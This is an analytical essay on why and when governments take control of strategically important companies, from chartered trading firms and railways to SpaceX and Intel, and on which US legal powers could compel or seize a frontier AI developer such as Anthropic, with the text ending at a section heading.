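Foreign ownership and foreign rivalry better explain why governments want to step in than when they do. The US Navy had been at odds with Marconi's company since 1899 but did not take over its American stations until 1917. Britain wanted to displace the Royal Niger Company because of rivalry with France, but completed the takeover after settling with France. Foreign ownership cannot explain what happened to the East India Company, Wagner or Blackwater, which belonged to citizens of the states that acted against them.

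Governments tend to respond quickly to open defiance, but they usually stop short of a takeover. The East India Company refused to recall Hastings in 1782, and Parliament created the Board of Control two years later. American Marconi resisted naval censorship in 1914 and lost the use of a station until it gave in. Wagner's mutiny sped up a takeover that the defence ministry had already ordered. Neither the railways nor the Hudson's Bay Company had defied a government in this way. When Musk threatened to retire the Dragon spacecraft in 2025, US officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found that they needed most of them. Governments seem to punish defiance mainly when they can manage without the company.

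Scandal over harm to outsiders has been the weakest trigger for government intervention. Congress did require new rules for armed contractors within five months of Blackwater's killings at Nisour Square. But after the Bengal famine of 1770, Britain did not put the East India Company under supervision until the Company ran short of money, and there is no sign that Wagner's killing of civilians in Mali influenced Moscow. None of the takeovers in the table happened mainly because a company had harmed outsiders. The victims usually had little influence over the government that could have acted. Iraq was an exception, because its government could revoke Blackwater's licence and end contractors' immunity.

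### Why rivalry might protect a company

Marcuzzi and Terzi offer a reason for delay that is missing from these five explanations. A government competing with another state regards its leading company as a national asset. It leaves the company alone, which Marcuzzi and Terzi call forbearance, because restraining it might let the rival state catch up.

The government's dependence grows while it waits. SpaceX's share of the mass launched into orbit rose from less than 10 per cent in 2014 to almost 80 per cent in 2025. In 2025, 72 per cent of its launches carried its own Starlink satellites. Frequent launches reduce its costs, cheaper launches let it expand Starlink, and Starlink's revenue pays for better rockets. Competitors without their own satellite network find it hard to keep up.

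A company in this position can also obstruct its government's foreign policy. The Dutch East India Company worked against Dutch efforts to make peace with Portugal. After killing English company employees at Ambon, in what is now Indonesia, it resisted a settlement with England for decades, although the two countries had common enemies. Marcuzzi and Terzi think the United States is coming to depend on a company "whose cooperation it can court but not command". They expect reform to wait until a crisis makes further delay too harmful.

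Their account of corporate power comes from Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy. She distinguished *relational power*, the ability to make others do what they would rather not do, from *structural power*, the ability to shape the conditions in which others make their choices. Gwynn, in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, quotes her definition of structural power as "the power to decide how things shall be done". A company uses relational power when it talks a minister out of a regulation. It has structural power if it owns the only suitable rocket, because others must then plan their satellites around its prices, schedule and technical requirements.

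Strange identified four sources of structural power: control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that SpaceX is strong in all four. It provides military communications, controls most access to orbit, attracts investment easily and learns more from its launches than any competitor can.

But Strange argued in 1988 that the United States had kept its structural power, and she counted "the corporations dependent upon it" on the American side. By that reckoning, SpaceX's strength is also Washington's, at least while they agree. Strange put more emphasis on companies gaining authority at states' expense in *The Retreat of the State* (1996), which is closer to Marcuzzi and Terzi's concern. In *Strangely inspired* (2025), Haggart and Germain want to revive her framework, but they acknowledge that she never defined a "structure" and accept the criticism that she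 did not adequately explain how her four structures interact.

A company's structural power helps explain why a government hesitates to step in, but not when it will stop hesitating. The East India Company's place in public finance helped make it seem too important to fail, but its need for a loan in 1772 gave Parliament leverage over it.

### When rivalry hastened control

In several cases rivalry made governments act sooner. France's ambitions in West Africa led Britain to replace the Royal Niger Company after only thirteen years. Japan's army used the war with Russia to argue for buying the railways. In 1919, American naval officers wanted to keep the best long-distance transmitter out of British hands, and within months General Electric had bought control of American Marconi. Fear of American expansion was also one of the reasons for ending the Hudson's Bay Company's rule, although Marcuzzi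 and Terzi include the company among their examples of late intervention.

A narrower version of the forbearance argument can fit these cases. Rivalry protects a company while ministers think the company is their best means of competing. If it looks too weak to hold off the rival, or belongs to the rival, the same competition gives them a reason to replace it. The Royal Niger Company could not face France alone, and American Marconi had a British parent. SpaceX is an American company that Marcuzzi and Terzi put about ten years ahead of its competitors, so forbearance toward it should be especially strong. The lack of any announced penalty over Starshield fits this prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Musk was a political ally of the president and a major donor to his party.

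Reform does not always follow a crisis. The East India Company lost powers in 1813, 1833 and 1853 because its privileges came up for renewal. India's railways are an even clearer example, because the colonial government bought majority stakes in private lines on dates that contracts had fixed decades earlier. Bogart and Chaudhary (2015) studied these purchases in *Off the Rails* and found no evidence that productivity fell afterwards.

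### The trouble with a list of takeovers

A list of takeovers is not enough to establish whether financial trouble causes them, because it omits the companies that governments left alone. Suppose that eight out of ten companies that governments took over had first run short of money. If eighty out of a hundred companies that governments left alone had also run short of money, financial trouble would not distinguish the two groups.

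Choosing cases by their outcome creates a selection problem that can change a study's conclusions. Geddes's *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* retested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to their outcome, and reached a different conclusion each time.

The table includes three cases without a takeover, which helps a little. But all three became well known because of a dispute, so the table still lacks companies that served their governments for decades without one. It also omits most of the occasions when a supposed trigger did not lead to a takeover. For example, American companies kept running the railways through almost all of the Second World War, so a major war was not enough by itself to cause a takeover.

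Choosing a fair comparison group is difficult too. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, notes that debates about such bias often get stuck on this question. SpaceX could be compared with every military supplier or only with those that had no substitute. The second group would probably have a higher rate of takeovers.

Even when there are many other cases to compare, individual histories are still useful for checking which event came first. Wagner's mutiny, for instance, came after the order to sign contracts, so it cannot have caused that order.

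### What statistical studies have found

Bogart's study of railways addresses much of the selection problem by including years without nationalizations. He collected figures on track ownership in 35 countries and colonies between 1860 and 1912, and treated a fall in privately owned mileage as a sign of nationalization. Eighteen of the 35 nationalized a significant share of their railways.

Governments nationalized more when their neighbours had greater military strength, measured by such things as troops, military spending and steel production. Being at war made no clear difference. This fits the cases in the table, where war brought temporary control and Japan's purchase had more to do with preparing for the next war. Checks on the executive reduced nationalization. In Switzerland, the federal government tried to buy a railway company in 1888 but dropped the plan. Voters rejected a second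 proposed purchase in 1891 and only later approved a larger one. The size of these effects is uncertain because the comparison covers only a few dozen countries.

Bogart also found that higher incomes were associated with more nationalization where the railway network was dense and less where it was sparse. One reason may be that investors in a dense network have already spent their money on track they cannot remove. A government that wants the profits gains most by waiting until private companies have finished building and customers can afford to pay.

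*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) found that governments were more likely to nationalize oil producers when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. An earlier version, summarized on VoxEU, covered 73 nationalizations of foreign-owned producers between 1960 and 2002. The pattern held even when the economists compared each country only with itself at other times.

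Governments sometimes seize oil companies even though they could raise taxes and leave the experts in charge. Çakır Melek (2014), in *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"*, found significant productivity losses after oil nationalizations. Guriev and his co-authors argue that seizures still happen because no outside authority can make a government keep a tax agreement. The company has to rely on the government's interest in future production and on any domestic checks that hold the government to the agreement. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth $7 billion to the government in the long run. If seizing the oilfields would bring in $5 billion, the government leaves the company alone. If a price rise increases the immediate gain to $10 billion, it may seize them, even though the country would produce more oil under the old arrangement.

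*Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi 2014) estimates the chance that a country would nationalize in a given year, using data on 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005. It counts a country as nationalizing when the state set up an oil company in which it held a majority.

| Change | Estimated yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Oil price rises from average to far above average (three standard deviations) | From about 1% to 4% |
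| Country moves from full autocracy to full democracy | From 3% to less than 1% |
| Country joins OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation | From 1% to just under 5% |

Countries were also more likely to nationalize soon after others had done so, perhaps because they had seen the others get away with it. The evidence on democracy was weaker than that on prices. Even with all these factors, nationalization was hard to predict. Mahdavi's model gave the United States a 10 per cent chance in 1974, its highest ever, but it never nationalized its oil industry. Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, when prices were low. Mahdavi thinks resentment was part of the reason, since Britain had been taking a larger share of the profits than Iran.

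### How far the oil studies apply to a state's own companies

The oil studies mostly cover governments confronting foreign companies. Foreign shareholders cannot vote in the host country, whereas domestic owners can fund politicians and go to court. Oil also stays in the ground when a company leaves, but many strategic services depend on staff and software that a government could not easily replace. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) notes a similar difference between oil and AI. Oil companies came to a country for a resource it already had, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them. Ukraine's relationship with SpaceX is closer to the AI pattern, because Ukraine could seize the terminals on its territory but not the satellite network they depend on.

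The finding about political institutions probably applies more widely, because it appears in both the oil and the railway studies. It also fits the contrast between Russia, which gave Wagner three weeks to sign contracts, and the United States, where Congress spent more than a year deciding what to do with the railways after the First World War. The finding about prices is harder to apply, because no government in the table took over a military or communications service mainly for its profits, although a government short of money might want a profitable company's revenue.

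Bogart links threats from powerful neighbours to more state control, which seems to contradict Marcuzzi and Terzi. Their findings may differ because they concern different kinds of company. A Japanese railway did not compete with Russian railways for customers, so Japan's government could buy it without giving Russia a commercial advantage. SpaceX competes with foreign launch companies, and the United States could lose its lead if it managed a takeover badly.

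## When is a contract enough, and when does a state need ownership?

A government that doubts it could manage a takeover well can try to write a better contract instead, but no contract covers everything. A ministry that buys satellite links can specify speeds, regions and the number of terminals without foreseeing that its soldiers will mount the terminals on interceptor drones. Economists call such an agreement an *incomplete contract*. Whoever has residual control decides what happens in situations the contract does not cover.

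Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, built an economic model of this problem, mainly with prisons in mind. In the model, a government either owns a facility and employs a manager to run it, or pays a contractor who owns the facility. If a contract could settle every question in advance, the choice would make no difference.

### How the model works

The person running the service can develop two kinds of idea. One saves money but harms quality in a way the contract does not forbid, such as hiring cheaper guards. The other improves quality. The results are:

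- Benefit to the public = B₀ − b + β
- Cost of the service = C₀ − c

B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and cost of the basic service described in the contract. A cost-cutting idea saves c but reduces quality by b. An idea for improving quality adds β, the value of the improvement after paying for it. Developing either idea also takes effort.

A contractor can cut costs without asking anyone and keep the whole saving, while the public suffers the resulting harm. But to get paid for an improvement, it has to negotiate with the government, and under the model's assumptions the two split the gain equally.

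A public manager needs permission for both kinds of idea, so the two sides take the harm from a saving into account when they bargain. The government can also replace the manager, but in the model it would then lose a share λ (lambda) of the idea's value. The two sides split that share equally, so the manager gets λ/2 of the net gain.

Suppose each idea takes effort worth $3 million and λ is one half, so a public manager gets a quarter of any net gain. The table compares two services, in millions of dollars.

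| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Saving (c) | 10 | 10 |
| Harm to quality (b) | 1 | 9 |
| Value of the improvement (β) | 10 | 4 |
| What a contractor does | Both | Only cuts costs |
| Total gain under a contractor | 13 | −2 |
| What a public manager does | Neither | Neither |
| Total gain under public ownership | 0 | 0 |

For service A, the contractor earns $10 million from the saving and $5 million from the improvement, so both are worth the effort. A public manager would get only $2.25 million and $2.5 million, so would pursue neither. Contracting is better by $13 million.

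For service B, the contractor still cuts costs because it keeps $10 million. Counting the harm and the effort, the cuts leave everyone together $2 million worse off. The contractor does not develop the $4 million improvement, because half of its value is less than the effort would be worth. The public manager again does nothing, which is now the better result. But serious harm alone does not justify state ownership. If service B's improvement were worth $10 million, the contractor would develop it as well as cutting costs, and contracting would be $5 million better than state ownership.

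Hart and colleagues favour private companies for making weapons, because innovation is valuable and the government can specify a weapon precisely. They would keep foreign policy inside the government, since ministers change their minds often and a contractor could charge for each change. They would also keep the armed forces public, because the government can dismiss a general it suspects of planning to rebel, but would have to wait for a company to break its contract before removing it.

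### A service the supplier can change remotely

Military communications are like weapons in that innovation matters a great deal. They are also like foreign policy, because the supplier can change the service at any time, as the Starshield restrictions showed.

A contract is probably enough if the government can list the uses it cares about, detect a change quickly and switch to another supplier. If it expects its needs to shift during a war and has no other supplier, it needs the right to approve or reverse changes itself. Buying the equipment may not provide that right. Hart and colleagues point out that a government can own a prison and still sell a company the right to run it, which gives the company residual control for as long as the arrangement lasts. The same would be true of government satellites that only the supplier's staff could operate.

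### What the model leaves out

In the model, each side can see what the other has done, even if it cannot prove it in court. Secrecy makes this less realistic. If the terms are classified and the supplier holds the network logs, a customer may not know whether a failure is a fault or the supplier's decision. The two sides in the model can also renegotiate without delay, and they always reach an efficient bargain. An army whose drones are crashing cannot bargain for weeks, and may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

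The government is the only possible customer in the model. A supplier with a larger civilian market can better afford to lose a military contract, and it may refuse a military use that would frighten its other customers.

The basic model also assumes that officials want what is best for the public. Hart and colleagues then consider politicians who don't. A corrupt politician will privatize too much, because a company will pay a larger bribe for a lasting contract than a manager will pay for a job that could end the next day. A politician who depends on public-sector unions will privatize too little. Hart and colleagues do not consider a government that might use the service to spy on its citizens or punish its opponents. In that case, state ownership would remove the protection the public gets from a company's power to refuse. So the argument for state control depends partly on whether courts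 and legislators can restrain the state.

### Five measures short of ownership

Marcuzzi and Terzi propose five ways to reduce a government's dependence without making its leading company less competitive, mainly for the United States.

| Measure | Historical precedent they give | Residual control the state gains |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in government contracts | Renewals of company charters | None, unless the contract lets the state approve changes, but fewer questions stay open |
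| A second supplier | The end of the East India Company's Indian trade monopoly in 1813 | None over either company |
| A government representative on the board | The governor-general appointed in 1773 | A vote at most, unless the seat carries a veto |
| A minority stake | French and Portuguese royal shareholdings | None automatically; it depends on the rights attached |
| Joint purchasing by allies | None | None |

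Some of these precedents are weak. The East India Company still governed British India after 1813, and the governor-general sat in Bengal, not on the company's board in London. The Portuguese crown supplied 80 per cent of the capital of its Asian venture, which is a majority stake. The French king's one-fifth is a fair example of a minority stake.

Contract conditions also need somebody to enforce them. Hart and colleagues describe a private immigration detention centre in New Jersey whose operator told its guards not to share information with the government officials working there. The operator sometimes broke its contract, and the immigration service did less about it than it could have.

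A seat on the board gives the government information more reliably than it gives control. RCA, for example, restricted sales of its tubes even though a naval officer attended its board meetings.

Of the five options, a second supplier looks the most useful in an emergency, because the government does not have to foresee the dispute or win a vote. Allies could share the cost of creating one, but Marcuzzi and Terzi admit that strained relations may make this unrealistic for now.

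A *golden share* is a share that gives the government a veto over certain decisions, however little of the company it owns. Unlike an ordinary minority stake, it transfers residual control over those decisions. Fortune (2025) reports that the US government took one when it allowed Nippon Steel of Japan to buy U.S. Steel.

### Do state stakes ruin technology companies?

R Street, an American free-market think tank, opposes even small government stakes. Responding to proposals for stakes in AI companies, it argues that state ownership of technology companies reliably leads to stagnation and favouritism, because managers backed by the state have less reason to take risks and more reason to court politicians. It adds that a government that is both shareholder and regulator faces fewer checks on its interference.

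R Street's first example is Deutsche Telekom. The German state kept a large stake in the company after privatizing it in 1996. The company protected its old copper network, and Germany fell behind other European countries in broadband. But privately owned telephone companies protect old networks too. R Street contrasts Germany with Scandinavia, where the Norwegian and Swedish states also kept large stakes in their former monopolies, Telenor and Telia.

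R Street concedes that Airbus, the European aircraft maker, had mixed results. In 2006 its A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule, and French and German leaders bargained over which country's workers would lose their jobs. The immediate cause of the delay was wiring that did not fit, because German and French engineers had used incompatible versions of their design software. Dividing the work between countries for political reasons probably made such a mistake more likely. Even so, it is hard to say that Airbus stagnated, since it has become Boeing's equal.

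The third example, the carmaker Renault, is about control more than performance. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily from 15 to almost 20 per cent. It then blocked a resolution to keep one vote per share, so that a new law could give long-term shareholders, including the state, double votes. France used ordinary shares and its own legislation, though R Street presents the case as an example of a golden share. R Street also calls the state's control "limitless", although the government had to buy more shares to win this vote.

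U.S. Steel is a better example of what a golden share can do. R Street says the Trump administration used its special rights to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. That may have been bad for the company, but it gave the government control over a decision that managers would normally make.

These cases show that governments with stakes do interfere, especially over jobs, but not that stakes reliably cause stagnation. R Street chose companies that had run into trouble and did not compare them with similar companies without a state shareholder. Britain, by contrast, held a stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company but left commercial decisions to its managers.

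Governments also buy stakes for reasons other than good returns. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for about 60 per cent of the company and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). Whether the rescue was a failure depends on what GM's collapse would have cost. A state might similarly accept slower innovation for a supplier it can rely on in a war, but then the stake must carry rights that make the supplier more reliable.

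### What the United States got with its Intel shares

In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel, paying with $8.9 billion in grants that Intel was already due to receive. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, sets out the terms. About $5.7 billion came from a grant for Intel's factories, and the other $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence.

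The government must vote its Intel shares as the company's board recommends, except on proposals that would break the stake agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply with the agreement, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. The shares do carry votes, although Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had told CNBC that they would be non-voting. Intel announced that the government would have no seat on the board and no right to inside information.

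The government did get some leverage over Intel's foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. If Intel's stake in that business falls below 51 per cent within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. At a market price of $100, the government would get $24 billion of shares for less than $5 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. That would give Intel a strong reason to keep the foundry business, though it could still sell it.

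In return, the government gave up much of its contractual control. Intel had signed an agreement for grants of up to $7.8 billion (Intel, 2024). According to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), payments depended on construction milestones, and the Commerce Department could suspend or end the funding if Intel failed to finish a project on time. The stake deal released Intel from its obligations under that agreement as far as the law allowed, leaving only those for Secure Enclave. The government gave up its right to withhold money over unfinished factories and received shares that it usually cannot vote as it likes.

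Much of the US government's influence over Intel came from sources other than its shareholding. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes Intel's notes of a call in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's board called the proposed terms unattractive in its minutes. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won improvements such as the immediate release of the grants.

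The informal influence continued after the deal. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Tan called Lutnick before announcing a $15 billion share sale, and that Lutnick approved. The published terms did not require the call. Officials have also urged Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX to work with Intel, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in eWeek's *White House Encouraged Apple to Use Intel Foundry* (2026). They raised the idea with Apple during talks over chip tariffs, which gave them leverage that shareholders don't have.

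This supports R Street's worry about favouritism, since the government now profits when Intel wins customers. The evidence of stagnation is weaker. By August 2026 the government's investment had risen 375 per cent in value, although Intel's foundry business had lost $10.4 billion over the previous four quarters.

A court may void the government's stake in Intel. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, argues that the agreement is void because no law allows the government to acquire shares in the company. Intel had warned investors in a filing that a court or Congress might later find the deal unauthorised. A federal judge in Delaware was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

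## Which legal powers could the United States use, and where do they stop?

Paisner argues against the Intel stake on the principle that the US government normally needs a law authorizing it to acquire a company's property. The same principle limits seizures. Congress had already passed the necessary acts when the government took over the railways and wireless stations in 1917. In 1952 President Harry Truman tried to take over most of the steel industry without such a law.

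### Truman and the steel mills

During the Korean War, steelworkers planned to strike from 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. A few hours before the deadline, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. They obeyed under protest, and the companies sued. Truman reported the seizure to Congress twice, but Congress took no action.

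The Supreme Court ruled against Truman on 2 June, six votes to three by Annenberg Classroom's count. In the main opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black held that the power to seize had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and found it in neither. Two statutes allowed seizures, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. It called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act of 1950, "much too cumbersome" for the crisis.

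Lawyers now rely more on the separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He sorted presidential actions into three groups:

- If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest, and courts would strongly presume that a seizure was lawful.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on events more than on legal theory.
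- If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its weakest.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group because Congress had laid down other procedures. In 1947 it had also rejected an amendment that would have allowed the government to seize plants in emergency labour disputes.

The decision did not rule out every seizure without a statute. Justice Tom Clark voted against Truman only because Congress had prescribed other methods. He thought that if Congress had not done so, the president's power would depend on how grave the emergency was. Another justice in the majority said the case was not comparable to an imminent invasion. A president who seized an AI developer during a real attack might do better in court than Truman.

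### What the Defense Production Act still allows

The Defense Production Act is in force until 11 December 2026 under a stopgap spending law that the U.S. Congress passed in September. Congress had not passed another by 30 November, though Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, considered a further stopgap the most likely outcome. The Act last lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority over other customers' orders, but existing priority contracts continue, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

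The Act no longer lets the government requisition property. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of the Act's seven titles expire in 1953, including Title II, which granted that power. If a president seized an AI developer today, the company would probably argue that Congress had withdrawn the power, which would put the seizure in Jackson's third group. The government would argue that Congress had left the question open.

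The Selective Service Act of 1948, better known for the military draft, still contains a narrower seizure power. The president can take over a plant that fails to fill a compulsory order for the armed forces. Congress wrote this power for goods and factories, so it may not cover a model that customers use as an online service.

The remaining parts of the Defense Production Act still give the government broad powers. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the three main powers in Title I, from most to least established. The government can put its orders ahead of other customers', which it does regularly, including for software. It can make a company accept a contract. It can also allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary for national defence, but it has barely used this power since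 the Korean War.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government could use allocation to claim so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The paper adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

Title VII lets the government demand information. President Joe Biden used it in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. His order has since been rescinded. Requiring companies to hand over the weights would go much further than requiring reports about them, and no court has decided whether Title VII allows the government to do so.

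Congress may narrow these powers. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). No senator had introduced a matching bill by August.

### Powers designed for other problems

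The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a threat from abroad and then block transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest. This could cut a developer off from foreign customers and investors. The president can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently struck down most of the emergency tariffs President Trump imposed under the Act, because judges doubt that Congress grants vast powers in vague words.

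Patent secrecy orders are narrower still. A 1951 law lets the patent office forbid an inventor to publish an invention described in a patent application if disclosure would harm national security, though the inventor can claim compensation. But developers generally protect their weights and training methods by keeping them secret, so they have no reason to describe them in an application. Another law, which grew out of the one that protected radio manufacturers in 1918, lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission and pay later, but it does not oblige anyone to hand over a secret file.

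Export controls can cover AI model weights. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send controlled technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals inside the United States, which could prevent some of a developer's own researchers from accessing its models. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

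The Communications Act of 1934 kept much of the president's old power over wireless stations, and Congress later added a similar power over wires. If the president proclaims that there is a war or a threat of war, the government can close or use "any facility or station for wire communication", paying the owner just compensation. This would cover internet cables and perhaps the data centres that deliver a model's answers, but not model training.

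| Power | What it could compel | What it probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Delivery of a service the company already sells | Transfer of the model |
| Allocation | Perhaps delivery on new terms, or a halt to private training | Transfer of ownership |
| Title VII demands | Disclosure of tests, security and training plans | Delivery of a service |
| Emergency economic powers | A halt to dealings with foreigners | Transfer of a US-owned company |
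| Patent secrecy orders | A halt to publishing an invention in an application | Disclosure of anything kept as a trade secret |
| Export controls | A halt to release abroad | A halt to sales inside the United States |
| Communications powers | Closure or state use of networks in a war emergency | Retraining or transfer of a model |
| New act of Congress | All of these, including transfer of the model | Transfer without compensation |

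A new act of Congress would be the safest legal basis for a takeover, since it would put the president in Jackson's first group, but it would still have to respect the Constitution. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the largest AI companies hand over half their stock to the public, arguing that they had built their models on other people's work without paying for it. The law professor Ilya Somin, writing for The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), called this an unconstitutional taking. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours free markets, agrees and argues that calling the transfer a tax would not solve the problem. A tax paid in money would be easier to defend but would give the government no control.

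### What counts as just compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If it takes something permanently, the owner normally receives what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller at the time. If it takes something temporarily, the owner usually receives a fair rent, plus compensation for any damage beyond normal wear.

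When the government takes over a business temporarily, it may owe more than rent for the building. In 1942 the US Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, for more than three years to wash soldiers' clothes. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers. A jury set the rent at $70,000 a year. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Kimball could also claim for the lost value of its regular delivery routes. If the Army had bought the building permanently, the company could have used the money to reopen elsewhere and keep its customers, but building a second laundry made little sense when it would get the first one back.

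Compensation can also be very small. The government seized the Pewee Coal Company's mine in May 1943 to prevent a strike and returned it that October. In 1951 the Supreme Court ruled, again by five votes to four, that this was a taking, even though the company's managers had kept running the mine. Pewee lost about $36,000 while the government was in charge but received only $2,241.26. That covered extra payments to miners that the government had required, and the other losses would have happened anyway.

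Unlike a laundry or a mine, a model's weights can be copied, so the government could take a copy and leave the company with the original. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Lawfare reports that Musk's AI company, xAI, has made a similar argument against a California law requiring developers to describe their training data, claiming that forced disclosure would be an uncompensated taking. The owner of the weights might lose little more than a licence fee if the government kept its copy secure, but could lose most of the model's value if the copy leaked.

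### Pricing a frontier AI developer

Anthropic's valuation shows why the bill would be large. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, twelve days before the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it. That was 12.5 times the $30.4 billion the Pentagon requested for all its activities under the Act in the 2027 fiscal year. The percentages below are assumptions, and a higher valuation today would increase the resulting figures in proportion.

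| Basis for payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| The February valuation | $380 billion |
| The same, after fear of a seizure has cut it by 40 per cent | $228 billion |
| The February valuation plus 25 per cent for control of the whole company | $475 billion |
| One year's use, at a rent of 8 per cent of the February valuation | About $30 billion |
| One year's use, paying only for costs the government imposed, as with Pewee | Possibly very little |

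The highest and lowest prices for a permanent purchase differ by $247 billion. Courts normally ignore a fall in value caused by the planned taking, so the company would ask for the price from before the threat. The government could reply that the shares fell because competitors had released better models. It could also argue that the earlier price partly reflected hopes of government contracts. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to pay the owner of a requisitioned tugboat for a price rise caused by the government's own wartime demand.

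Much of an AI developer's price reflects models it has not built yet, which depend on staff who may leave. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier AI developer, expects any model the government obtains to fall behind the best competing models within a few months. The government could argue that it should not pay for researchers it never acquired, but the owners would reply that the seizure drove those researchers away.

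These difficulties might help a company stop a seizure before it began. The Supreme Court settled the steel case immediately, instead of leaving the companies to sue for money later, partly because the damage would be hard or impossible to measure.

### Can the government order a company to retrain a model?

Hegseth's threat raised this question, but Lawfare reports that the administration apparently dropped the threat within days, so no court had to rule on the question. Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the government might have made.

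The milder demand was for an unmodified Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government could argue that this was an existing product on new terms, which the allocation power seems to allow. Anthropic could argue that its restrictions were part of the service and that it sold no version without them. Federal rules normally let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government, but that neither argument is conclusive.

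Retraining Claude to remove its refusals would be harder to justify, because the result looks like a new product. The government could still argue that the Defense Production Act covers retraining, since the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, says that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies supply products they do not normally make. The FBI met similar resistance in 2016, when a judge refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, but it was relying on a general law about court orders, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion. Joel Dodge, an expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, said that the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something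 the company considered unsafe.

Ordering a company to retrain its model might also violate the company's freedom of speech. If choosing how a model responds is like editing a newspaper, an order to change those responses could force the company to express views it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in 2024 that some algorithmic decisions about what users see are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Some lawyers deny that training a model is expression. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes the middle position that the First Amendment may protect some algorithms and outputs without preventing regulation. The government could avoid much of this dispute by doing the retraining itself, but it would first need the model's weights.

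Disobeying such an order is a crime, so a company that received one would probably obey under protest and, within days, ask a court to suspend it. Baker points out that the government may get what it wants without giving the order, because the possibility that it will use a power is often enough leverage.

### Can it make the staff stay?

When the government takes over a company, it does not gain a right to the employees' work. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and courts do not normally order people to keep working for an employer. The Defense Production Act provides for a reserve of industry executives who can enter government service, but they are volunteers.

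The military draft is the best argument that the government could compel AI researchers to work. The Supreme Court upheld the draft against a Thirteenth Amendment challenge in 1918, and Congress could in theory draft researchers and assign them to work on models. In May 1946, President Truman asked Congress for power to draft striking railway workers. The House agreed by 306 votes to 13, but the strike ended that day and the Senate removed the provision.

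Congress would find it easier to limit where researchers go next. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers there can usually change employers freely. If Congress classified their research, they could still resign, but they could not use the secret parts in a new job. Mark and Scher think a law classifying AI research would face First Amendment challenges.

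## What control have governments already taken over AI developers?

No government had seized a frontier AI developer by December 2026. The US government had gone furthest against Anthropic. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company, barred it from defence work and temporarily restricted access to one of its models, while US intelligence agencies kept using its software.

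### The two uses Anthropic refused

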